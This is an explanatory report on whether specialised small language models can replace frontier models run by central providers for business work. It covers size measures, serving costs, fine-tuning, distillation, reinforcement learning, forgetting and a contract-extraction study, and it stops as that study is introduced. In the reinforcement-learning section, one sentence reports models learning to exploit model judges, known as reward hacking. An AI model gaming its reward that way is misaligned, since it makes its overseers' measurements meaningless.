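# Does valuable business AI have to come from ever-larger models and central providers? The evidence from specialised small models

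## The assumption and the terms needed to test it

Language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Businesses use them to pull terms out of contracts, answer customers, write software and summarise documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A business normally uses a frontier model over the internet and pays according to use, without holding a copy. Other models are small enough to run on one or a few processors, and some companies train them further for a single domain or task. How much commercial work these smaller models can take over matters both to the firms that buy AI and to the firms that have committed very large sums to data centres, expecting customers to keep sending requests there.

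*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, May 2026), by four researchers at the legal-software company Onit, describes that expectation as a central assumption of the AI market: commercially valuable AI for enterprises "must remain tightly coupled" to ever-larger models, massive spending on infrastructure and centrally hosted providers. The researchers contrast it with their finding that Olava Extract, a contract-reading model Onit trained, scored slightly above five frontier models in their test at a lower cost per document. Later, the paper describes the assumption as a belief about "state-of-the-art" enterprise AI. The change matters because a company can earn money from a model well short of the state of the art. A frontier model's lead on hard tests would support a belief about the state of the art, but it wouldn't settle the question of commercial value, which is what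 a buyer cares about.

It is easier to document how much money rests on the assumption than whether it is true. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, puts the 2024 market for hosted access to large models at $5.6 billion and that year's investment in the supporting cloud infrastructure at $57 billion. According to the paper, investors accept this tenfold gap because they expect central hosting of general models to remain the industry's normal arrangement and the investment to pay back within three to four years. NVIDIA sells processors to data centres of every kind and also publishes small models, so it has an interest in both approaches. Investment pledges have since grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records a pledge of $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate project alone.

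### What a model is and who runs it

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it stores and uses to calculate which token is likely to come next. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 124 million parameters. At 32 bits each, those parameters fill about half a gigabyte. A higher parameter count generally goes with better output, and the count directly determines how much computing the model needs.

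Training adjusts a model's parameters using large amounts of text, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. By the standard rule of thumb, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Training takes about six, because working out the corrections to the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as the prediction itself. A developer pays for training when it makes a model, and someone pays for inference every time the model is used.

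People easily confuse the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, repeats a report that a legal version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. CMS then supposes that an eleventh must still be a lot of money, because frontier models cost so much to train. But the ratio fits figures from Fireworks AI, a company that rents out training and inference, and those figures are for running the models. Attempting 100 legal tasks cost $84 with the adapted Kimi model and $954 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

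Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples or rewards from a chosen task. A specialised model is one that has been fine-tuned for a domain, task or company. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually a stronger one.

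An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, normally for a price per token. The OECD distinguishes the developers that train a model from the providers that sell access to it through an API. One company may do both, and several providers may sell access to the same model. In this report, a central provider is any company that serves models to many customers from data centres it owns or rents.

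Users can reach a closed model only through the API or a chat window. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text; the system may contain one model or several. The same paper defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) requires only that anyone may freely download and adapt the parameters. Neither definition requires the developer to publish the training data. A company can self-host an open-weight model, which means running it on hardware that the company owns, or rents and controls.

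### Three measures of size

Researchers measure a model's size in at least three ways, and a model can be large on one measure and small on another. This is because of a design called mixture-of-experts, which divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model's total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to produce a given token.

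Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how far the two can diverge. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, the model's information page, lists one trillion total parameters, 32 billion active ones, and 384 experts of which each token uses eight, plus one expert that every token shares. Two approximations turn those figures into hardware:

- memory for the weights ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter
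- operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a trillion parameters take two terabytes. Compressing them to four bits should cut that to about 500 gigabytes, but the compressed files are somewhat larger because they usually keep some parts at higher precision. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a computing centre's guide, gives about 2 terabytes for the 16-bit version and 594 gigabytes for the compressed one. An H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them in one server have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the compressed version but not the 16-bit one. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from the makers of widely used serving software, specifies eight H200s or about 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

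Computation looks quite different. Twice 32 billion is 64 billion operations per token. A dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, would need two trillion operations at the same total size, about 31 times as many. Kimi K2.6 therefore needs the memory of a trillion-parameter model and roughly the arithmetic of a 32-billion-parameter one. (Long inputs add to both sums, because the model must also store and consult what it has already read.)

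The active count also understates how much of such a model a busy server has to read from memory. Servers process requests in batches, and different requests use different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the expected share of expert weights read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where b is the number of requests in the batch and s is the number of experts divided by the number active for each token. The formula assumes that requests spread evenly and independently over the experts. For Kimi K2.6's 384 experts, s is 48, so a single request requires reading about 2% of the expert weights, 32 requests about half and 100 requests about 88%. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model at each step, though it still computes with only the active parameters for each token.

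Studies that praise "small" models may mean different things by the word. The NVIDIA paper defines a small language model by hardware, as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical. In 2025 that meant most models below ten billion parameters, but the threshold will change as consumer devices improve. Lincoln and colleagues go by active parameters, and count a mixture-of-experts model as small if its active parameter count is in the range of smaller dense models, whatever its total. They publish no parameter count for Olava Extract, but their set-up implies a ceiling. They ran it at 16 bits on two H200s, whose combined 282 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 140 billion parameters, and fewer once the contracts take up memory. A model near that ceiling would be far too big for a laptop. Kimi K2.6 is large by the NVIDIA definition,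 though someone could argue that it is small by Lincoln and colleagues' definition.

### Size, specialisation and control

A model's size, specialisation and control are separate properties, but the assumption treats a large model, a general model and a centrally hosted model as one product. Size refers to parameters and hardware. Specialisation refers to the training the model has had. Control refers to who holds the weights, who operates the machines and who can change or withdraw the model. Every combination is possible, and the combinations that don't fit the assumption show which part of it a given piece of evidence tests.

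| Case | Size | Specialised? | Who runs it | What remains of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, bought through an API | 8 billion parameters | No | Central provider | Central hosting, but not large size |
| Kimi K2.6 on a company's own server | 1 trillion total, 32 billion active | No | The company | Large size, but not central hosting |
| Kimi K2.6 bought through Microsoft | The same | No | Central provider | Both |
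| Specialised model trained and served on a rented platform, such as Harvey's Tenet during its training | 2.8 trillion total | Yes, for legal work | Platform company, on the customer's behalf | Large size, and central hosting in part |
| Olava Extract on two H200s | Unpublished; at most about 140 billion | Yes, for contracts | The company | Neither |

Central providers have sold access to small models for years. Erdil cites a 2024 price of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Fireworks AI's service. If every business switched to models of that size and bought them that way, central hosting would survive and only the demand for very large models would fall. Conversely, a company can run a trillion-parameter model, far larger than those discussed in the small-model literature, in its own server room. Hugging Face lists four Dell server configurations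 that can run one such model, Kimi K2.6, so a company can buy the machine, download the weights and process its documents without sending them to an outside provider.

Open weights alone do not give a buyer control. Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.6* offers the same trillion parameters as a hosted service run with Fireworks AI, and leaves customers to judge whether data sharing between the two companies meets their compliance rules. The buyer could in principle move the model elsewhere, which gives it some leverage in negotiations, but day to day it is in much the same position as any other API customer.

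A company that builds its model on a rented platform is harder to classify. *Tenet Research Preview* describes a legal model that Harvey, a legal-software company, built by fine-tuning Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to K2.6, with LoRA on about 150 GPUs over two months. Fireworks AI supplied the training service and also hosted the copies of the model that attempted the practice tasks. Tenet is specialised but not small, since its base model has 2.8 trillion parameters, though Harvey has also worked on a specialised model with 27 billion. A company in this position decides what its model learns and when to replace it, but uses another firm's machines. Whether it is independent of its providers depends on terms that can't be inferred from parameter counts, above all whether it can take the finished weights and run them elsewhere at a tolerable cost.

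### If the frontier weights were free

To separate the arguments for small models from the arguments for control, suppose a company were given a frontier model's weights for free, with full rights to run and retrain them. Which reasons for preferring a small model would remain?

Many of the reasons for choosing a small model would disappear if a company were given a large model to run on its own machines. Lincoln and colleagues list the practical constraints of third-party APIs as data control, security review, predictable cost, model versioning and long-term availability. A company running the large model itself could keep its documents in-house, stay on one version for as long as it liked and know its hardware bill in advance, and no supplier could withdraw the model. These benefits come from running the weights oneself, whatever the model's size. The company could also fine-tune the large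 model on the same data as the small one, so reliable formatting and knowledge of the company's own practice would no longer be reasons to prefer the small model. Even accuracy would give little reason to choose the small model if both had equal training, although it might still do better on a particular test.

Anyone given a large model for free would still have to pay to run it. The nearest real case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models in its comparison, but consistently beat the others (Kimi, 2026). Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company released the full weights in July 2026 for anyone to download, modify and run. The download is free, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar processors) to serve the model.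 At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than eight H200 GPUs can hold.

Adapting a very large model also takes a lot of computing. According to the NVIDIA paper, fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours. Harvey used 150 GPUs, which comes to more than 200,000 GPU-hours if they ran throughout the two months. Much of that difference comes from the kind of training, since Harvey trained its model repeatedly on long legal assignments, but a small model would have needed less hardware for the same training. Large models also cannot run in some places, such as on a laptop or a device with no connection.

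Small size therefore matters for control because of cost. A small model makes self-hosting affordable for companies that could never keep 64 accelerators busy, and for most companies that is probably decisive. But the link between size and control depends on how much work a company has. A bank with enough work to keep the machines busy could have full control of a very large model, while a firm with a few hundred contracts a month might leave even two GPUs idle for most of the day.

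### Four claims about a workload

A workload here means a recurring job with a given volume, a required standard and limits on where its data may go. Four claims could make the assumption true of a workload, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Ability: only the largest models can do the work to the required standard.
2. Cost: a central provider can do the work more cheaply than a company running its own model.
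3. Durability: any lead that a specialised model gains is soon lost to newer general models.
4. Dependence: a specialised model still relies on large models and central providers.

The NVIDIA paper argues for small models, but first presents a strong version of the ability claim, which is that a large model will always outperform a small one of the same generation on any single language task. This claim rests on scaling laws, which describe how measured performance improves with size, and on a hypothesis that only large models have room for abstract concepts that carry over from one domain to another. The paper replies that scaling studies hold the architecture fixed, while small models can use designs suited to their size. It adds that a small model can be fine-tuned for the task or given more time to reason, and that well-designed systems break hard problems into pieces too simple to need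 deep abstraction.

Large models can also be fine-tuned and given extra reasoning time, so those replies cannot show that small models outperform large ones. They can show that small models reach the standard a job requires. That is enough to counter the assumption, which depends on the claim that only the largest models will do, not just that larger models are better. Breaking problems into pieces is a less straightforward reply, because whatever divides the problem may itself be a large model.

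Whether a model is good enough then depends on where the standard is set and how a test measures it. Extraction studies often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds). Precision of 80% and recall of 90% give an F1 of about 0.85, which may be good enough where a person checks each answer. Harvey's legal benchmark uses the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion in the marking scheme. Harvey's training tasks have about 50 criteria on average. A model that met each of 50 criteria 98% of the time, independently, would pass the whole task only about 36% of the time. A modest difference in reliability can therefore determine whether a model is usable for long assignments, though it may hardly matter for short ones.

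Behind the cost claim is a physical fact about GPUs. To produce a token, the processor must read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. Erdil writes the GPU time per token, for a dense model on one GPU with short inputs, as the larger of two quantities:

- reading time: (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (batch size × memory speed)
- arithmetic time: (2 × parameters) ÷ (operations per second)

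Serving a model costs less per token when requests are processed together in a batch. An eight-billion-parameter model at 16 bits occupies 16 gigabytes, and an H200 GPU reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so each pass over the weights takes about 3.3 milliseconds. Ten requests in a batch share that pass, so each token takes up a tenth of the time a single request would, and larger batches save more until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A central provider can fill its batches with requests from many customers. A company running its own specialised model has only its own traffic, so it may use little of the capacity it pays for, and it must also pay staff to run the system. The NVIDIA paper accepts this objection and calls the matter unsettled, but points to better scheduling software and falling set-up costs. Its estimate that a seven-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve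 than one with 70 to 175 billion compares model sizes. It does not settle whether the company or a provider should serve the model, since a provider can serve small models too.

CMS bases the durability claim on experience, reporting that models for medicine, law and finance have repeatedly seemed likely to rival the large ones but have often been overtaken by the next generation. Its summary suggests that models tuned to one firm, such as a hedge fund, may last longer than models tuned to a profession, because they draw on private information and judgement that frontier developers cannot obtain. This is plausible, but a result from a single date cannot confirm it. An overtaken model is also not necessarily a loss. It may already have repaid its cost, it may still be good enough, and its owner may be able to repeat the training on a newer open-weight base.

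A company can depend on outside providers both to make a model and to run it. Onit's training answers came from a frontier model, and Harvey started from Moonshot's weights. CMS warns that Chinese base models may also bring geopolitical risk. Dependence in making a model ends, in a sense, once the weights are on the company's disk, but it returns at the next retraining. Relying on a provider to run the model is a continuous dependence. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* gives this as Harvey's motive, explaining that each call to an outside model means paying a competitor and that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one. The cost becomes fixed only if Harvey pays for capacity. If it paid a platform by the token, it would be paying a different company, but the cost would still vary with use.

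The dependence claim is also broader than the other three. Small models could take over most of the daily work while someone still had to train very large ones as teachers and bases. The assumption would then be false for the businesses that use AI but partly true for the industry that supplies them.

### "Must" and "usually"

Onit's wording contains the word "must", so read literally it is a universal statement that one sound counterexample would refute. A sound counterexample requires more than a benchmark win. The workload has to be one that companies pay for. The specialised model has to meet the standard in a fair comparison, and the cost calculation has to include idle hardware and staff. The model also has to stay good enough for long enough to recover its training cost, and it has to run without a central provider. A single test on a single date can establish the first few of these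 points, but not how long the advantage lasts.

Few investors need valuable business AI to come only from large, centrally hosted models. A data-centre owner can earn high returns if it usually does, and a single counterexample can't refute that weaker claim. Testing it requires evidence about what share of workloads specialised models can handle and how much those workloads are worth.

The share of work that small models could take depends heavily on whether one counts requests, tokens or value. The NVIDIA paper argues that most subtasks inside AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step work, are repetitive and narrow. That claim concerns the number of calls. If a firm sends nine short extraction requests for every long legal analysis, and the analysis uses fifty times as many tokens as one extraction, small models could handle the extractions and so take 90% of the requests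 but about 15% of the tokens. Harvey's figures suggest that such a gap is realistic, since one attempt at a long legal task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. The share by value could differ again, in either direction, depending on what the firm charges for the analysis and how much staff time the extractions save.

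## How a smaller model is specialised for a task

A frontier model has to handle requests in any field. A model that reads only supply contracts returns the same fields in the same layout each time, and it doesn't need to know chemistry, poetry or most of the world's languages. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service, writes in *LoRA Without Regret* that the leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters because they must represent the patterns in all written knowledge. A narrow task uses only a small part of that knowledge, and a smaller model may have room for that part.

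Training a model for a specific job can reduce the advantage of size. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on tasks from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, such as classifying posts and predicting hashtags. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter version led the 7-billion one by 6.0 points on a benchmark of eight such tasks (58.9 against 52.9). After training, it led by only 2.2 (69.0 against 66.9), and the small model beat every general model in the comparison, the best of which scored 62.2. However, training lowered the small model's score on one task, labelled "gender", from 88.1 to 70.5.

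A specialised task still requires general abilities. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering a medical question requires ordinary reading comprehension, and that answering a legal one may require general reasoning before any point of law arises. Developers therefore normally start with a model that already reads and writes well, and adapt it.

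### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of the job, each with the answer it should produce. For each token in the answer, the training program checks how probable the model made that token, given the ones before it. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 1.61 if the model gave the correct token a 20% chance, and about 0.11 if it gave it 90%. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss and moves on to the next batch of examples.

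After several passes through a small dataset, the model starts to memorise the examples, and its loss on examples it hasn't seen begins to rise. Developers track this loss on a separate set of examples and stop training when it starts to rise.

This kind of training works well for a fixed format, a house vocabulary or consistent treatment of routine cases. It works less well for long answers, because during training the model always continues from correct text, but in use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. An early mistake can lead it into situations that the training never covered.

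### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the training program has to keep several extra values for each one. It usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model. LoRA avoids most of this by training only a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and their product has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. The constant α, often 32, sets the correction's scale. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

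At rank 32, A and B together have about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, so developers train 1.6% as many numbers. Computation falls by less, because each example still passes through W in both directions. For an N by N matrix, Thinking Machines Lab counts 2N² + 6Nr multiplications per token with LoRA and 3N² with full fine-tuning, so LoRA needs about 68% as many in this case.

A correction this small can be enough, depending on how much the model has to learn. In the company's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the corrections covered all the model's layers and not just the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. When there was more data than the correction could hold, LoRA learned less efficiently. By the article's estimates, memorising text takes at most about one bit per token, and a network can store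 about two bits per parameter. A rank-32 correction to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 87 million numbers, so it could in principle hold some 175 million tokens. The finance dataset that Li and colleagues used has 6,251 training examples, which would come to 12.5 million tokens at 2,000 tokens each.

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in LoRA, and academic work is more cautious. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so two models with equal scores on a task may behave differently outside it. In *LoFT*, Tastan treats the performance gap between the two methods as real and narrows it substantially by making LoRA's updates follow those of full fine-tuning more closely.

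### Distillation

In its simplest form, distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model, called the teacher. This requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed frontier model, as it was for Onit. Developers who can also see the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word can train the smaller model to match them. These probabilities show which other words would also fit. For example, the teacher might give "terminate" 70% and "cancel" 25%, but its written answer would include only one of them.

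In both cases the student practises on the teacher's text and not on its own. On-policy distillation corrects this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token of it by a simple rule:

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is about 3.9; if both gave it the same chance, the penalty is zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the methods to learning chess. Training on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into, while on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

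On-policy distillation can take much less computation than the alternatives. According to figures from Qwen's developers that the article reproduces, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. The comparison excludes the computation used to make the teacher, so it applies to a company that can get a good teacher for free. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised a student from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation than it estimated, by extrapolation, for further training on teacher-written answers. The higher figure includes the computation needed to generate those answers.

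A stronger teacher does not always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the student and teacher need compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already met in training. In its tests, teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family looked the same from the student's side. In practice, the teacher must also provide the probabilities it assigns to text written by another model, which a closed model that returns only text can't do.

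### Reinforcement learning from group scores

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a way of scoring attempts. One widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, a checker gives each attempt a reward, and the training program works out how far each one stands above or below the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

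The program then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose a model tries eight times to find the notice period in a contract and succeeds twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model learns essentially nothing from the question. The starting model must therefore already succeed sometimes. A model that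 succeeds in 1% of its attempts would fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large reasoning model, on groups of 16 answers to each question. Fixed rules rewarded only correct final answers and the required layout, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers avoided using a trained model to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges, a problem known as reward hacking. They did use one for general helpfulness, for which they had no rule, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

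Business tasks differ in how easily a program can check the results. A program can check an extracted date or whether code passes its tests, but it can't reliably check whether a legal memo is persuasive. Training on work like the memo therefore needs human marking or a model judge with a detailed marking scheme, which raises the risk of reward hacking.

Each attempt in reinforcement learning also gives the model very little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates roughly one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA correction to Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters, which is more than enough to store that information, and in the company's tests it did as well as full fine-tuning. Because each attempt supplies so little information, reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model facts, though it can change how the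 model approaches a task.

### What prompting and retrieval can do without training

A company can often do much of the specialising without changing any of the model's weights. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual options. A prompt can contain just an instruction, or add a few worked examples from which the model infers the format. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. The choice and order of worked examples can change the results substantially, and Guo and colleagues found that including examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse.

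Retrieval works better than training for supplying facts, especially facts that change. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to only 43%. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that ordinary training lets a model recall facts only in the form in which it learned them, which may be one reason the score stayed low. A retrieval system gives the model the relevant page and can use a new price list on the day it appears. But *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that retrieval depends on whether the collection covers the question, how well the index works and which passages the search selects.

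| Method | What it changes | What it teaches well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | Instructions, simple formats | The model rereads the instructions at every call |
| Retrieval | The input | Current and private facts | Fails if the search misses the right passage |
| Supervised fine-tuning, including on a teacher's answers | The weights | Formats, vocabulary, routine judgements | Needs good answers; weak at recovering from its own errors |
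| On-policy distillation | The weights | A teacher's behaviour, including on long answers | Needs a suitable teacher with visible probabilities |
| GRPO | The weights | Strategies for tasks that a program can check | Needs a reliable score and some early successes |

Companies can combine these methods by giving a fine-tuned model retrieved documents, and can train it to use them in a particular way. But a high score alone doesn't show what a fine-tuned model learned. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning an answer format or a shortcut. A fair test of whether training was worthwhile compares the fine-tuned model with the original model given a good prompt.

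### Adding the domain data earlier

All the training methods above start from a finished general model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (March 2026), by researchers at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation for model training, tested whether that is too late to introduce specialist data. The researchers used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music notation and mathematical proofs. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, of which the domain data made up between 0.1% and 5% and general text the rest. At 5%, the domain data was repeated about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on the same domain data and compared it with a model trained on that data only during fine-tuning.

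Mixtures of 1% to 5% consistently did better. The loss on unseen domain text was lower by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Because loss falls slowly as training grows, these small reductions meant that the mixed models needed 1.75, 1.56 and 1.40 times fewer pretraining tokens, respectively, to match the ordinary model's best result. Accuracy rose by up to six percentage points on a mathematics test and four on a music test. The small mixed model also beat an ordinary model with three billion parameters on proofs, and closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes on music and 23% on chemistry. It forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning too, because it had less left to learn.

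This supports the idea that the right training can make up for some model size, at least among models of one to three billion parameters. The approach is less useful to a company with a modest archive. With only 3 million to 30 million domain tokens, the benefit shrank as pretraining grew longer and could become negative, because the model saw the same text too often. Adding the data near the end of pretraining worked better for the 30-million-token set, though results for the smallest set still suffered.

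Pretraining also costs more than fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that the one-billion-parameter model must process about a trillion tokens, or 50 million contracts at 20,000 tokens each, before its lower running costs offset the extra cost of training it instead of fine-tuning the three-billion one. A software vendor with many customers might reach that volume, but few single firms would. The computing needed for pretraining also grows quickly with model size and the amount of training data. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training an eight-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 400 times as much computing as training the model in the study.

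### Labels and held-out tests

Supervised training and scoring depend on someone deciding what the right answer is. Labels may come from a company's existing records, experts, users' behaviour or a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues used several of these sources. For conversation, where many replies are acceptable, experts compared the model's responses. The team then trained judge models, checked how well their judgements matched people's, and used the best judges to label more data. For tasks with definite answers, the team paired each correct answer with a wrong option or one of the model's own mistakes, and trained the model to prefer the correct answer.

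Teams commonly find wrong labels by having two people label the same items independently and checking where they disagree. They can also send an expert the cases where a trained model confidently contradicts the label. Simple programs catch some errors, such as a contract end date that falls before the start date. When Guo and colleagues used a model to judge pairs of answers, they asked it four times with the answers in random order, averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. This removes unstable judgements but not errors that the model makes every time, so a company that takes its labels from a frontier model still needs people to check a sample.

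A held-out test set contains examples that played no part in training or in any decision about training. Li and colleagues divided their finance data into 6,251 examples for training, 883 for choosing settings and 1,147 for a test that they ran once. Without a separate set for choosing settings, developers would pick whichever version happened to do best on the test, and its score would be too high. Near-copies can also inflate the score. If contracts from one template appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by remembering the template.

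Errors in the test labels can reverse a ranking. If the same frontier model labelled both the training and test sets and got 5% of the test labels wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, while a model that had learned to copy the labeller's mistakes could score 100%. A lead of one or two percentage points may also be due to chance, because with 1,147 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

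### Forgetting

Training on a narrow task can damage a model's existing abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on financial questions, its finance score rose from 34.2 to 61.5, but its average on three general tests fell from 57.8 to 50.4. In Thinking Machines Lab's company-documents experiment, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%.

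Fine-tuning can weaken a model in its target field as well as in general knowledge. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on legal and biomedical tasks, with 393,000 examples for each field. Full fine-tuning raised its score for identifying the holding of a court case from 52.3 to 76.1, but lowered its average over all the legal tests from 60.3 to 53.9 and its biomedical average from 66.2 to 50.7. A company that tested only the first task would have missed these declines. The same training harmed Qwen3 8B much less, and its legal average rose. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that nobody can predict the loss from the training method alone, and recommends running a broad test before and after training.

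Evidence is mixed on whether LoRA preserves a model's general abilities. In Cao and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning cut Llama's general average from 67.8 to 51.6, while LoRA cut it only to 66.3. Thinking Machines Lab found that a model trained with LoRA learned less from the company documents than one trained with full fine-tuning, and still lost some ability to follow instructions. The two studies used different training material and measured different abilities, so both results may be right.

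*RAFT* (2026) sorts the established remedies into three types, which are mixing general examples into the training data, penalising large departures from the original model, and restricting which weights can change. Work cited by *HyperRepair* (2026) reports that smaller learning rates, which change the weights less at each step, can also reduce the damage. Mixing in general examples is the easiest remedy to try. When Thinking Machines Lab made 30% of its training data ordinary chat, instruction-following recovered to 79%, but knowledge of the documents fell from 43% to 36%.

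Several newer methods use on-policy distillation with an earlier version of the model as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab took the model trained on the 70–30 mix and trained it further on its own answers to general prompts, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Instruction-following rose to 83% and document knowledge to 41%, close to the best score on each measure. *RAFT* also combines supervised training with on-policy distillation.

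Li and colleagues train one copy of the model on the domain, with a penalty for straying from the original, and then use that copy to correct a fresh one. This method scored 59.5 on finance and averaged 55.2 on general tests, compared with 61.5 and 50.4 for plain fine-tuning. It took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. The two-point loss on finance is close to what chance could produce on a test of that size. The method probably needs cleaner data than plain fine-tuning, because it puts extra weight on tokens that were unlikely under the original model, and wrong labels are often unlikely too.

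Other methods keep the old and new abilities in separate parts of the model. Cao and colleagues add an expert block for each field and a router that chooses between them, which raised Llama's legal average to 69.0 and its biomedical average to 68.4. The extra blocks use more memory, which offsets some of the saving from choosing a small model. *HyperRepair* leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and restores general abilities through an added path that the user can switch off. LoRA offers a simpler version of this safeguard, because a company that stores the correction separately can remove it to recover the original model.

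## The contract-extraction study that challenged the assumption

Onit made Olava Extract with two of the methods described above. A frontier model wrote 89,517 labels for a collection of contracts, and Onit used them to fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model with LoRA. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln and colleagues compared Olava Extract with five general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

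The study tested each model on 24 public contracts, with 26 fields to fill in. Eight fields were for the contract's text on a subject such as indemnity or confidentiality. The other 18 were for shorter answers, including the parties, the governing law, dates, notice periods, sums of money and whether a party could end the contract for convenience. The researchers scored the answers against 508 labels. They gave the general models instructions but no worked examples, while Olava had been trained on tens of thousands of answers.

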